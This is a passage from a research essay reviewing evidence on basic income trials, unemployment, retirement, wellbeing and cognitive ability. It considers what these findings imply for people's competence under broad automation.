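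Attrition, the loss of participants over time, may account for some of the rest. OpenResearch paid its comparison group partly to keep them involved, and 96% of participants answered the final main survey. In Germany, between 80% and 90% responded to each survey. German recipients had to complete the surveys to receive the payments, while the comparison group could stop at any time. This difference is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on mental health, and Bohmann and colleagues checked and reached the same view. The problem is much bigger for Finland's telephone survey.

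### A cushion rather than a life without jobs

Most recipients could not have stopped working without a large loss of income. The average American participant had about $21,000 a year before the trial, so quitting to live on the $12,000 payment would have left them with a little over half as much. In Germany, the payment matched or exceeded the poorest participants' entire previous income, yet employment did not visibly fall. But few people can have been in that position, and all of them knew that the money would stop after three years. Anyone who had quit would then have to explain the gap to employers.

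Recipients seem to have planned for the payments to end. American recipients did more to look for work in the final year, and the employment gap narrowed. In Germany, the shift to part-time work was largest in the middle of the trial and smaller in the last six months. A permanent payment might therefore have larger effects, especially since the American gap had been growing until the final year. The Kenyan payments last four times as long, but they are too small to replace a livelihood. Permanent payments, such as Alaska's yearly dividend, are usually small too.

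The trials still give good reason to doubt that people would slide into idleness as soon as the pressure to work eased. American recipients had 40% more household income for three years, unconditionally, and worked about 5% fewer hours. Over the whole trial, each gave up roughly 220 hours, or five and a half full-time weeks. If most people worked only because they were desperate for the next pay cheque, that much extra income should have changed their behaviour much more. Employment also held up in the German and Finnish trials, even when recipients had more money or no longer had to look for work.

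These trials are strong evidence against the claim that people are idle by nature, but they are weaker as a forecast of life under broad automation, because people respond differently to small and large changes. The biggest Massachusetts lottery winners, whose prizes far exceeded their wages, were much more likely to leave work than the trials' recipients. Most recipients may also have kept working less from a love of effort than because they still had their usual shifts, colleagues and career prospects while they received the money.

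## Wellbeing after job loss and after retirement

Most lottery winners and basic income recipients kept their jobs. Unemployed people and retirees have lost their daily work and colleagues, and many have less money than when they worked. Unemployed people are, on average, less satisfied and more distressed than people with jobs, but most retirees feel about the same as they did before they retired. This suggests that losing the daily activity of work is not enough by itself to make people miserable.

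### How much harm job loss does

The best-known estimate comes from *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009), which pooled 237 studies that compared people at a single moment and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people scored 0.51 standard deviations worse on measures such as depression, anxiety and self-esteem, so the average unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The gap was wider for men, for blue-collar workers and in countries with weak unemployment protection.

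Part of that gap exists before anyone loses a job. Using nine rounds of an Australian household survey, Olesen, Butterworth and colleagues (2013), in *Mental health affects future employment as job loss affects mental health*, found that poor mental health makes later unemployment more likely and that unemployment also worsens mental health. Paul and Moser looked for the first effect too and judged it weak, but a newer review estimates a much smaller gap. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, used only the 38 studies that followed people over time and put the difference at 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.30 SD. At 0.19 SD, more than four in ten unemployed people would be less distressed than the average worker. Symptoms eased by a similar amount or slightly more when people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rate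 the certainty of the evidence for both findings as low.

Deaths provide a check that doesn't depend on questionnaire answers. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, used Danish national registers to follow 33,070 men who had worked full-time, with little or no recent unemployment, before their workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. The researchers compared them with men at workplaces that stayed open, giving more weight to those most similar to the men who lost their jobs.

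In the published version of the study, as Chan and colleagues report it, the men's risk of death was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later. The earlier working paper, whose figures differ slightly, gives the long-run figure as an average. It puts the extra risk at 84% in the first year, 36% over the next four years, 17% over ten and 10% over twenty, so the extra risk near the end of the two decades was probably below 10%. Suicides and suicide attempts rose steeply in the first three years. Deaths from heart disease, alcohol and traffic accidents also increased, but cancer deaths did not.

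Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, found that the death rate of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Twenty years later, their annual death rate was still 10–15% higher. But Browning, Dano and Heinesen (2006), in *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes*, found no significant rise in hospital admissions for stress-related disease among Danish men who lost their jobs.

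Large percentages can also describe small numbers, because few men of working age die in any given year. For every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2020), in *In Sickness and in Health*, counted 115 extra deaths over two decades, and 40% of these were deaths of the men's partners. That leaves

115 × 0.6 = 69 extra deaths among the men themselves,

or about 0.7% of them. This is a serious harm, but it removes very few people from the pool of those who know how to do things.

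Researchers disagree about whether unemployment leaves a lasting psychological scar after people return to work. Several older studies found that it does, and that the damage may be worst for people who were unemployed when young. Chan and colleagues report that an American study by Rauf (2021) challenged this finding with updated methods. A later German study applied the same methods and still found lower wellbeing at least five years after people had started new jobs. The effect may differ between the two countries. If the scars do last, a period of mass job loss could affect people's motivation long after they had found something else to do.

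### A bad life made of good days

All these studies measure distress or satisfaction in general. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked people what they had done the previous day, how long each activity had lasted and how they had felt during it. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and felt sadder during similar activities. But their average mood over the day was no worse, because they spent more of it doing things they enjoyed.

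An example with invented numbers shows how that is possible. Suppose that an employed woman is awake for 16 hours. She rates her 8 hours of work at 5 out of 10 for enjoyment and her 8 hours of free time at 8. Her unemployed neighbour enjoys free time less and rates it at 7, but has 14 hours of it, plus 2 hours of job applications that he rates at 3. Their averages are:

(8 × 5 + 8 × 8) ÷ 16 = 6.5

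(14 × 7 + 2 × 3) ÷ 16 = 6.5

In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) used British time-use diaries and found that unemployed people enjoyed their days slightly more than employed people but were much less satisfied with their lives. Knabe and colleagues suggest that people's hour-to-hour feelings soon adjust to unemployment, but that they still judge their lives by the hopes they had when working.

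If people without work lost the will to do anything, as is sometimes claimed, they would probably feel bored or low while cooking, walking or seeing friends. The diaries show some of this, since the same activities bring them less pleasure. But the larger loss is in how they judge their position, and that judgement could change if society stopped expecting everyone to have a job.

### How retirees fare

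In American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, more than 90% of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. People over 60 rate their lives about as highly as the national average, even though their health and incomes tend to decline.

In a study that Chan and colleagues summarise, Wang followed people from work into retirement and found three patterns of wellbeing. About 70% of retirees felt much the same throughout, about 25% became less content at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often after leaving stressful or unhappy jobs. No group declined permanently. However, the data covered only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so anyone who fared badly and died sooner is missing.

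The strongest evidence that retirement doesn't usually make people feel ill comes from Sato and Noguchi (2025), *Heterogeneous associations of retirement with health and behaviors*, which followed about 107,000 people aged 50 to 70 in 35 countries. People rated their health as worse after they retired, but illness often causes retirement. When Sato and Noguchi used state pension ages as an instrumental variable to account for this, the result reversed, and retirement improved both men's and women's ratings of their own health. Women also became more active and smoked less, while men's habits barely changed. Some of the improvement may come from lower demands, since a bad back matters less to someone who no longer lifts boxes. The result applies to people who stop work because they have reached pension age, which is one of the gentlest ways to leave a job.

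Purpose fares slightly worse than satisfaction after retirement. Chan and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which retirees report slightly less purpose in life than people who work. This average combines losses and gains, as people who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom often feel more purpose when they retire.

People with demanding careers may lose more when they retire. In *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (2026), Stephen Hills, a former president of the *Washington Post*, cites two recent studies. In Sweden, people who had judged themselves by their success at work were more likely to show signs of depression after retiring. Among more than 3,000 Chinese retirees, former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers, though less so if they stayed socially active. Neither study shows that the career caused the depression, and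 Hills has reason to look for such cases because he is writing a book on people who tie their identity to their careers. But Paul and Moser found the reverse pattern for unemployment, which hurts blue-collar workers most, perhaps because unemployed labourers suffer more from lack of money and retired executives more from no longer being important. If so, broad automation with generous payments would be hardest on people like the executives, whose knowledge a society might most want to keep using.

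### Is it the money or the job?

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that a job has one manifest benefit, pay, and five latent benefits that nobody takes the job to get: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a share in a collective purpose. In her account, unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose the latent benefits. David Fryer replied in 1986 that they suffer mainly because they lose the pay. Lack of money stops people from planning ahead and acting on their plans, and Fryer thought this loss of agency caused most of the harm.

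If Fryer is right, a large enough income would prevent most of the harm in a rich, automated society. If Jahoda is right, people would need something besides income, and the five benefits are a first guess at what.

Chan and colleagues report that Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed Australians. Financial strain predicted distress better than any other factor, which favours Fryer's theory. Time structure, status and collective purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. But the study compared people at only one point in time, and a depressed person may describe the same week as emptier than a cheerful person would.

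In European surveys, unemployed people see friends and family about as often as workers do, and sometimes more often. But they take part less in clubs and paid outings, apparently because they can't afford them. Many also mix mainly with other people who are out of work, perhaps to avoid being judged.

### Work or cash in a refugee camp

A field experiment can separate the effects of pay from those of work by giving some people a job and others the same money without work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they had no legal right to work. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire.

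The researchers randomly assigned 149 neighbourhoods to three groups. For eight weeks, everyone answered a short weekly survey. The comparison group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for this, and the cash group received 450 taka. In the third group, people earned the same 450 taka on average by working three days a week. Four times each workday, they walked through their part of the camp and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them the information would help aid organisations plan services.

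The workers gained 0.21 over the comparison group on a combined scale of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. The cash group gained 0.06, which could be chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. Life satisfaction, however, rose clearly in both groups. That fits the evidence from Swedish lotteries, where money improved people's overall judgement of their lives more than their mental health.

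After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at a range of wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. About 55% preferred unpaid work to 200 taka for answering a brief survey, although 200 taka was about the average refugee's savings. (The paper's abstract gives 66%, but its detailed results give 55%.) A few may have hoped that the extra week would lead to another job, but former workers did not expect more work afterwards than the cash group did, and certificates of employment, which the researchers gave to a random half of participants, made no difference to the workers' wellbeing.

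Jahoda's list only partly explains the gain. Some workers received a calendar of their working days in advance but felt no better, which is weak evidence against time structure as a reason. Workers had few extra conversations, and people who had been idler at the start did not benefit more. The clearest change was in how much people thought they were worth to their families. This came mainly from men, who ranked themselves higher in the family when they had a job and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher with either.

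These results come from eight weeks of part-time work in a conservative and traumatised community, and the payments were far too small to make anyone secure. They are still the best evidence that a job can improve wellbeing by more than its pay does. The workers believed that someone needed their tally sheets. The experiment can't show whether they would have felt the same if they had known that a camera could do the job, which matters a great deal for broad automation.

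### Moving from unemployment to retirement

Some people go from being called unemployed to being called retired while their daily lives stay much the same. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, though their incomes and routines had hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant rise in benefits or social activity.

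Neither theory in its simplest form predicts this. The new retirees had no more money, structure or company than when they were unemployed. Of Jahoda's five benefits, only status had plainly improved, because people respect a retired man in his early sixties more than an unemployed one.

| Change | Money | Daily activity | Standing with others | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker loses a job | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
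| A worker retires by choice | Usually falls | Falls | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| An unemployed person reaches retirement age | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| A refugee receives cash | Rises | Stays the same | No clear change | Little change overall |
| A refugee receives a job | Rises | Rises a little | Rises in the family | Rises |

Across these cases, people's wellbeing is more closely tied to their status than to their money or how busy they are. But retirement also makes income more secure, since a pension lasts for life, while unemployment benefit may run out or depend on making many job applications. Fryer's point about agency could therefore still be right, because people can plan much further ahead when the same income is secure. Finland's basic income trial also removed the duty to look for work, and its recipients reported less mental strain, though that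 evidence is weak.

### Choice, expectations and other people's unemployment

People who feel forced into retirement are an exception to the usual pattern. Chan and colleagues find that their wellbeing declines much as it does in unemployment. Studies from Italy, Spain and elsewhere suggest that people who stop working to do something else, such as spend time with grandchildren, tend to keep their mental health, while people whom employers or illness push out often do not. In another study, mothers who were at home but wanted a job were the worst off, faring worse even than mothers who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

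This evidence relies on people's own judgment of whether their retirement was forced, and those who are unhappy with the result may be readier to say they had no choice. Researchers can adjust for health and income, but adjusting for the influence of hindsight is harder. Still, the same pattern appears among both retirees and mothers, so choice probably does matter.

In *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2023) pooled 46 samples from 29 studies that followed people over time in developed economies. They found that unemployment did more harm in countries where people felt more strongly that everyone ought to work. Most studies find that it hurts men more than women, presumably because people judge men more by their jobs. In Germany, living with a partner reduced the harm for women but increased it for men.

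If expectations cause so much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. The British study of people whose partners and neighbours were also out of work supports this, but other findings do not. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a review of 104 studies, found that the unemployment rate made no difference to how much people's mental health suffered. There were more extra deaths among Danish men where local unemployment was high. High unemployment probably has opposite effects, making joblessness less shameful but a new job harder to find. It can also make people who still have jobs feel worse, because they worry about losing them.

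The refugee camp is another reason for caution, because a small job improved people's mental health even though hardly anyone there had one. The men had grown up expecting to provide for their families, and living among thousands of other men without work had evidently not removed that expectation. Norms like this can last after the conditions that produced them have gone, perhaps for a generation.

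Money and public support could limit the damage in the meantime. According to a study that Chan and colleagues cite, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe. The two populations also differ in their attitudes to work, so welfare systems may not explain the whole gap. A comparison within the United States avoids some of that problem, and it shows that unemployment raises the risk of suicide less in states with more generous benefits. But the 2005 review found no effect of benefit levels on mental health.

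### What volunteering and hobbies can replace

Older people who volunteer report more satisfaction and purpose than those who don't, and they tend to be healthier. Some studies that Chan and colleagues review find these differences in people who volunteer as little as one hour a week, with only small further gains beyond two hours. The benefits seem larger when volunteers do a variety of things and feel that others appreciate them. Older people with hobbies also tend to have better mental health, especially if the hobbies involve physical activity. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to feel better, but those who bring up their grandchildren report more stress, particularly grandfathers.

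Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, and people often give up hobbies when they fall ill. Following the same people over several years solves only part of this problem, as it does in studies of retirement. The German basic income trial also gives reason to doubt that people will take up such activities just because they have free time, since its recipients did not clearly volunteer more.

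Evidence from deliberate programmes is more useful. Paul and Moser found that courses and other support for unemployed people reduced distress by about 0.35 standard deviations among those who remained unemployed, so at least some of the harm is treatable without a job. Participants in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a public work scheme that employed young American men on conservation projects during the Great Depression, lived about a year longer as a result, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. They also earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, but that gain depended on employers in the ordinary labour market wanting to hire them afterwards.

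In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) consider what a society should do if no such market exists. They argue that as machines produce more and human labour earns less, it becomes best to phase out work, starting with jobs that produce little and give workers little satisfaction. Everyone would receive an unconditional income, and anyone who valued the structure or meaning of a job could keep working for its own sake.

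Korinek and Juelfs argue that governments should encourage work only when it benefits others in ways that the wage does not cover, for example by keeping a society politically stable, or when people underestimate how much good their own jobs do them. Even then, they expect that society could eventually find better ways to provide the same benefits. They call this a conjecture, and the evidence on volunteering is too weak to confirm it.

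The refugees' choices are relevant to the second situation. More than half of them gave up money to keep working, so they did not seem to underestimate how much the job benefited them. But they had already done the job for eight weeks, and a young person who has never had a job can't compare working with not working.

The first people to stop working under broad automation would do so while most others still had jobs, which is when joblessness carries the most stigma. They would also include many of the blue-collar workers whom unemployment already hurts most. Yet people in hard jobs with little freedom often gain a sense of purpose when they retire, so the effect on wellbeing would depend heavily on whether the change looked like dismissal or early retirement. Governments can partly control this because they already set the age at which a person without a job counts as retired.

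### What wellbeing implies for competence

Low wellbeing could damage competence. Depressed people may have less energy to study or practise, and they may stop looking for opportunities to use what they know. In the refugee camp, the workers also did better on short tests of memory and arithmetic, which Hussam and colleagues tentatively attribute to their improved mood. If so, misery could reduce some of people's abilities until their circumstances improve.

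But distress alone is poor evidence that someone has lost a skill, because wellbeing can change while skills stay the same. The Germans who moved from unemployment to retirement became more satisfied around retirement age, though their skills had not changed much.

Contentment is also a poor guide to whether people have kept their abilities. The 70% of retirees whose wellbeing held steady in Wang's study could have forgotten most of their professional knowledge without changing that result. Unhappiness gives people a reason to act, and many unemployed people respond by retraining or applying for jobs. A contented retiree has little reason to keep up with changes in a former profession, and usually nobody asks them to. If broad automation felt more like retirement than unemployment, people would suffer less but might have less warning that their abilities were fading.

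## Cognitive ability after leaving work

Contented retirees might not notice their memory or reasoning getting worse, so researchers test them. The most common test asks people to recall a list of ten words straight away and again five minutes later. It is scored out of 20, and Europeans aged 50 to 70 average about 10. Since 2010, researchers have used scores like these to find out whether people decline faster after they stop working than age alone would explain. Some have found a large loss and others a large gain, occasionally using data from the same surveys.

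### What a job might do for the mind

The "use it or lose it" hypothesis holds that mental abilities weaken when people stop exercising them. A job makes people remember names, follow instructions and solve small problems every day, and many retirees have nothing that demands as much. The theory of cognitive reserve holds that school, work and social contact throughout life build a mental flexibility that later helps the brain cope with ageing and disease. Someone with a large reserve can have the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease and still perform normally, because they have found other ways to do the same mental tasks.

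The two ideas lead to different predictions about an accountant and a packer who retire on the same day. If "use it or lose it" is right, the accountant should decline faster because she has lost more mental exercise, unless she replaces it with something equally demanding. If reserve matters more, she should decline more slowly because her career has already protected her. Both ideas could be partly true, and *Retirement Effects on Cognitive Functioning* (Arnhold, 2026) treats them as complementary.

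If people keep the cognitive reserve they build at work, the first generation to stop working under broad automation would retain much of the ability they gained from their careers, and the loss would appear mainly in their children, who never built that reserve. If abilities depend on constant use, today's experts would start to decline soon after they stopped working, but they could prevent this by taking up something difficult.

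Decline might begin before people leave work. Rohwedder and Willis, whose 2010 paper started much of this research, proposed two mechanisms (quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *Mental Retirement*, 2019). The first is that retirees' surroundings are less stimulating. The second is that workers who expect to retire soon have less reason to take on mentally demanding tasks. The second resembles Russell's worry about learning, since people who expected machines to take over their work might stop developing their abilities years in advance.

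Work can also harm the brain. In a preliminary draft of *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, Coe, Arp and White (2025) point out that metalworkers may absorb toxic metals and that soldiers suffer more head injuries than most people. Night shifts disturb sleep, stress contributes to depression and heart disease, and office workers sit for much of the day. All of these are risk factors for cognitive decline, so some people might do better on memory tests after leaving their jobs.

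### How a pension age can stand in for an experiment

Economists became interested in how retirement affects cognitive ability partly because many countries have underfunded pensions and want people to work longer (Fonseca, Kapteyn and Zamarro, 2016). Since failing memory can also cause people to retire, most economists use the pension age as an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of retirement.

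Arnhold applied the method to 13,823 men and 12,053 women in a European survey, all of whom took part at least twice between 2004 and 2022. One group of men had spent their careers in full-time jobs of lower complexity, such as driving or clerical work. The calculation for them has three steps:

1. Estimate how much more likely the men were to be retired once they reached the state pension age, after allowing for ageing and for lasting differences between individuals. The increase was about 19 percentage points.
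2. Estimate how much their word scores changed at the same point. Working backwards from Arnhold's results, they fell by about 0.10 words.
3. Divide the change in scores by the change in retirement:

−0.10 ÷ 0.19 = −0.53 words.

Men who retired because they reached pension age therefore recalled about half a word less than they would have if they had kept working, a loss of roughly 0.16 standard deviations.

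The division enlarges any error along with the effect. If reaching the pension age changed average scores by 0.05 words for some reason other than retirement, the estimate would be off by about a quarter of a word, or half the effect. The method therefore depends on several conditions.

The method works only if the pension age affects when a substantial number of people retire. It did in Arnhold's data, but the method may work less well in the United States, where fewer people now stop work and claim their pension as soon as they turn 62.

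The pension age also can't depend on anything else that affects memory. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, women with more children can retire earlier, and other research has linked number of children to memory in later life. Comparing these women by pension age would partly mean comparing those with larger and smaller families, so Arnhold excluded them.

It is harder to be sure that the pension age affects memory only by making people stop work. A pension might ease the money worries of someone who keeps working. The unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, even though they had no job to leave. If better mood improves memory, as it may have done among the refugees in Bangladesh, reaching the pension age could raise the memory scores of people whose daily lives hadn't changed. Arnhold counts unemployed people as part of the labour force until they retire, so his results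 may include some of this effect.

The method also assumes that reaching the pension age doesn't cause anyone to go back to work, which seems safe, and that one person's retirement doesn't affect anyone else's memory. The second assumption can fail for married couples, since some studies find that retirement affects a spouse's health, but Arnhold got much the same results when he repeated his analysis without couples. Under broad automation, the assumption would fail entirely. People who retire today often have friends who are still working, but in an automated society those friends would be free too, and an estimate based on people who retire one at a time can't include the effect of their friends' free time.

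### From a large loss to no loss and back

Rohwedder and Willis compared older people in the United States and several European countries with different pension ages. They found that people who had retired because of their country's pension age had much worse memories. They adjusted only for age and measured everyone at one point in time.

Later researchers found that much of this apparent loss came from differences in education. Suppose people in one country mostly left school at 14 and can retire at 60, while people in another left school at 17 and retire at 65. At 62, the first group will probably recall fewer words, but they would have done so at 50 as well. Researchers who ignore schooling will attribute the whole difference to retirement. According to Coe and colleagues, leaving out education made the original estimate far too negative.

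Coe and Zamarro (2011) used a similar method within Europe, but adjusted for education and family structure and excluded people with certain health conditions. They found no significant effect. Their data also covered only one point in time, so they could not see whether anyone's score had changed.

Mazzonna and Peracchi (2012) used two rounds of the European survey and changes to pension rules in the 1990s to compare people of different ages within the same country. They adjusted for people dropping out of the survey and for people's tendency to do better on a test they have taken before. They found that scores fell faster after retirement. Bonsang and colleagues (2012) compared Americans' scores with their own earlier scores and also found a loss, most of it soon after retirement.

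In a second paper, Mazzonna and Peracchi (2017) estimated that each year of retirement lowers cognitive ability by 6% of a standard deviation. But people who left very physically demanding jobs gained half a standard deviation at once. If they then declined at the same yearly rate as everyone else, the gain would last for

0.5 ÷ 0.06 = about 8 years.

Some American employers offer staff a financial incentive to retire early, and Coe and colleagues (2012) used these offers, rather than pension ages, as an instrument. They found that longer retirement made no significant difference to the cognitive scores of white-collar workers and improved those of blue-collar workers.

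Mosca and Wright (2018) studied women in Ireland, where the marriage bar, a rule since abolished, forced many women to leave their jobs when they married. Each additional year away from work slightly reduced cognitive ability in later life. Of the people in these studies, the women affected by the marriage bar had the experience most like broad automation, because they had to stop work young and stayed out of it for decades. However, most ran a household, which people in an automated society might not need to do in the same way.

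Other studies support the idea that people lose cognitive ability after they retire. Tumino (2016), in *Retirement and Cognitive Abilities*, found that retirement lowered British workers' cognitive scores, though less for women in routine jobs. *The dynamic and heterogeneous effects of retirement on cognitive decline*, a study of 21 countries, found considerable losses over the ten years after retirement.

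### The newest results

Recent research uses better data and more careful methods, but the results still conflict.

Germany raised women's earliest retirement age from 60 to 63 for those born after 1951. *Retirement and cognitive abilities* (Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues, 2026) used this reform to study women aged 63 to 67. The women took the word-recall test, listed words from a category, and did the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. Each year of retirement reduced fluid ability by about 13% of a standard deviation, but the study found no effect on crystallised ability. An earlier version, *Effects of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, estimated a 6% loss of crystallised ability, which could have been due to chance, so a small loss remains possible.

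The women's health improved at the same time. Doctors diagnosed fewer of them with high blood pressure, depression and sleep problems, and diagnoses of cognitive disorders did not increase. So poor health can't easily explain the lower scores, and Bergschneider and colleagues suggest that the women may have had less to occupy their minds. If so, people could feel better and be healthier yet become less sharp, which is close to what writers on enfeeblement fear.

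*The impact of work on cognition and physical disability* (Banks, Cribb and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among women in England aged 60 to 63, after the government began raising their state pension age from 60. Women who stayed in work did substantially better on two cognitive tests, and they walked faster unless they had sedentary jobs. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, whose researchers took part in the study, estimates that only about one in ten affected women worked longer because of the change. The rest had to wait longer for a pension without earning more. If the financial strain lowered their scores, the study would understate how much work helps.

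*Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function* (Sato, Noguchi and Inoue, 2025) found the opposite. The researchers began with 12,811 people in 19 countries who were working in 2014 or 2015, recorded two years later who had retired, and tested everyone's memory two years after that. Their main analysis covers 7,432 people who were neither almost certain to retire nor almost certain to keep working. On average, the retirees recalled 10.8 words and the workers 11.1. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups but did not use the pension age as an instrument, they found no effect of retirement. With the instrument, they found that retirees recalled 1.35 more words than they would have if they had kept working, a gain of 0.42 SD.

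The gain appears only with the instrument. Sato and colleagues think this is because people in poor health are more likely to retire, which hides the benefit in simpler comparisons. They suggest that retirees have less stress and more time for exercise and sleep. The estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4 words.

*Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?* (Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner, 2026) studied people in the United States who lost work before they could claim a pension. It used each local area's mix of industries to predict how many jobs the area would lose. If car making declines nationally, for instance, an area with many car factories will lose more jobs than one with few, regardless of how good its workers' memories are. Cognitive scores fell further in areas with larger predicted losses, mainly among men aged 51 to 64.

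*Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline* (2026), a column for the economics website VoxEU, describes how much employment affects cognitive decline. Between the ages of 51 and 61, the share of American men with a job falls by 18 percentage points. If it fell by only 9 points, their average cognitive score would be 0.1 standard deviations higher, about as much as men normally lose over those ten years.

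| Study | People | What changed who worked | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergschneider and colleagues | German women aged 63 to 67 | A later early-retirement age | Retirement lowers fluid ability by 0.13 SD a year |
| Banks and colleagues | English women aged 60 to 63 | A later state pension age | Staying in work raises scores, mainly for single women |
| Sato and colleagues | Workers in 19 countries, mostly in their sixties | Reaching a pension age | Retirement raises word recall by 0.42 SD |
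| Arnhold | European men and women aged 50 to 70 | Reaching the state pension age | Mixed at first, then a loss of about 0.02 to 0.04 SD a year for most groups |
| Kouchekinia and colleagues | American men aged 51 to 64 | Local job losses | Halving the usual fall in employment raises the average by 0.1 SD |

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they define retirement differently. According to research that Coe and colleagues cite, nearly half of American retirees don't stop work all at once, and more than a quarter go back to work. Sato and colleagues count anyone who describes themselves as retired or partly retired, even if they still have a job. Arnhold excludes people who returned to work after retiring, and Kouchekinia and colleagues study employment rather than retirement. But these differences can't explain the whole conflict, because Sato and colleagues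 still found a gain when they left out the partly retired.

The instruments also affect different people. A pension age mostly changes the plans of people who can afford to retire when the pension starts but would otherwise have kept working. A factory closure affects men who may have wanted to work for another ten years. People who feel forced out of work suffer more distress than those who choose to leave, so their memories may suffer more too, but none of these studies directly compares forced and voluntary retirement.

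The effect may also depend on how long someone has been retired. Arnhold found that women from complex full-time careers recalled about 0.4 more words when they first retired, but the gain had disappeared among those retired for at least a year. With each further year, women in every group lost 0.05 to 0.09 words, and men from full-time careers lost 0.09 to 0.15. A brief improvement followed by a slow decline would explain why studies of recent retirees sometimes find a benefit. But it doesn't fit the results of Sato and colleagues very well, because they tested people at least two years after recording them as retired and still found a large gain.

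Studies disagree about how people's former jobs affect their cognitive ability after they leave work. Mazzonna and Peracchi found that people leaving very physical work gained the most, but Sato and colleagues found that people with physically demanding jobs were among those who gained least, while professionals and clerks gained more. Arnhold found that men from simpler full-time jobs lost memory when they retired, while men from complex ones showed no clear change at first, which supports the idea of reserve. Japanese and American studies reviewed by Coe and colleagues also found that mentally demanding careers protect men after retirement. But according to Neuroscience News, an American study by Andel and colleagues (2023) found a steeper decline among people who had been to college, which fits "use it or lose it" better.

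Studies also disagree about how retirement affects men and women. In an Australian study, retirement lowered only men's scores. In an American one, overall ability fell only among women, though memory declined in both sexes. Sato and colleagues found that women benefited more than men, but studies of the German and English reforms found that women lost ability when they retired. Arnhold suggests that women may keep up wider social networks after retirement. Women's earlier careers also vary more than men's, so a difference between the sexes in one country may reflect which women had jobs there.

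Results also depend on which ability a study tests. *The Impact of Working Beyond Retirement on Cognitive Function* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese people who kept working past retirement age had better memories than those who stopped. Work had little effect on their executive function, which includes planning, switching between tasks and resisting distraction. The study had no natural experiment to rule out the possibility that people who were already doing better were more likely to keep working. It still suggests that a memory score can change without a similar change in other abilities.

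The German and English results deserve more weight than the gain that Sato and colleagues found. Each compares women within a single country whose pension ages differed because of when they were born. Sato and colleagues rely partly on differences between countries, which also differ in many other ways. They reduce this problem by adjusting for each person's earlier test score and many other characteristics, but a reform within one country leaves less to adjust for.

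Still, some of the estimated losses seem too large to take literally. American men lose only about 0.1 SD between ages 51 and 61, so a loss of 0.13 SD in every year of retirement would be more in one year than they normally lose in ten. Older women may decline faster than men in their fifties, and the German tests were different. But if the loss continued at that rate for ten years, it would reach 1.3 SD, and families and doctors would surely notice. The estimate describes the first years after retirement and shouldn't be extended much beyond them.

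The American result raises a similar problem. If keeping 9 more men in every 100 at work raises the average score of all 100 by 0.1 SD, and only those 9 benefit, then each of them must gain

0.1 ÷ 0.09 = 1.1 SD,

the equivalent of about 17 IQ points. It is hard to believe that having a job makes that much difference. More likely, a local slump also harms people who keep their jobs, for example by lowering their pay, making them anxious or closing the services they rely on. The method shows that failing memories did not cause the job losses, but it can't rule out these other effects of a slump.

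The combined effect of a slump may be more relevant to broad automation than the effect of one person's job. In *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline* (Rogelberg, 2026), David Neumark, one of the study's economists, said the result was a reason to consider the consequences of "a really large-scale decline in employment". Automation could take work from whole districts at once, as the decline of an industry does, but it need not make them poor. If poverty causes much of the cognitive loss in a slump, generous payments could prevent that part of the loss.

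### Is the decline established?

Some researchers treat the question as settled. *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline* describes earlier research as generally showing that longer employment delays decline. A 2021 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *Postponed Retirement Slows Cognitive Decline*, states without qualification that postponing retirement protects people against decline, apparently regardless of sex, education or occupation.

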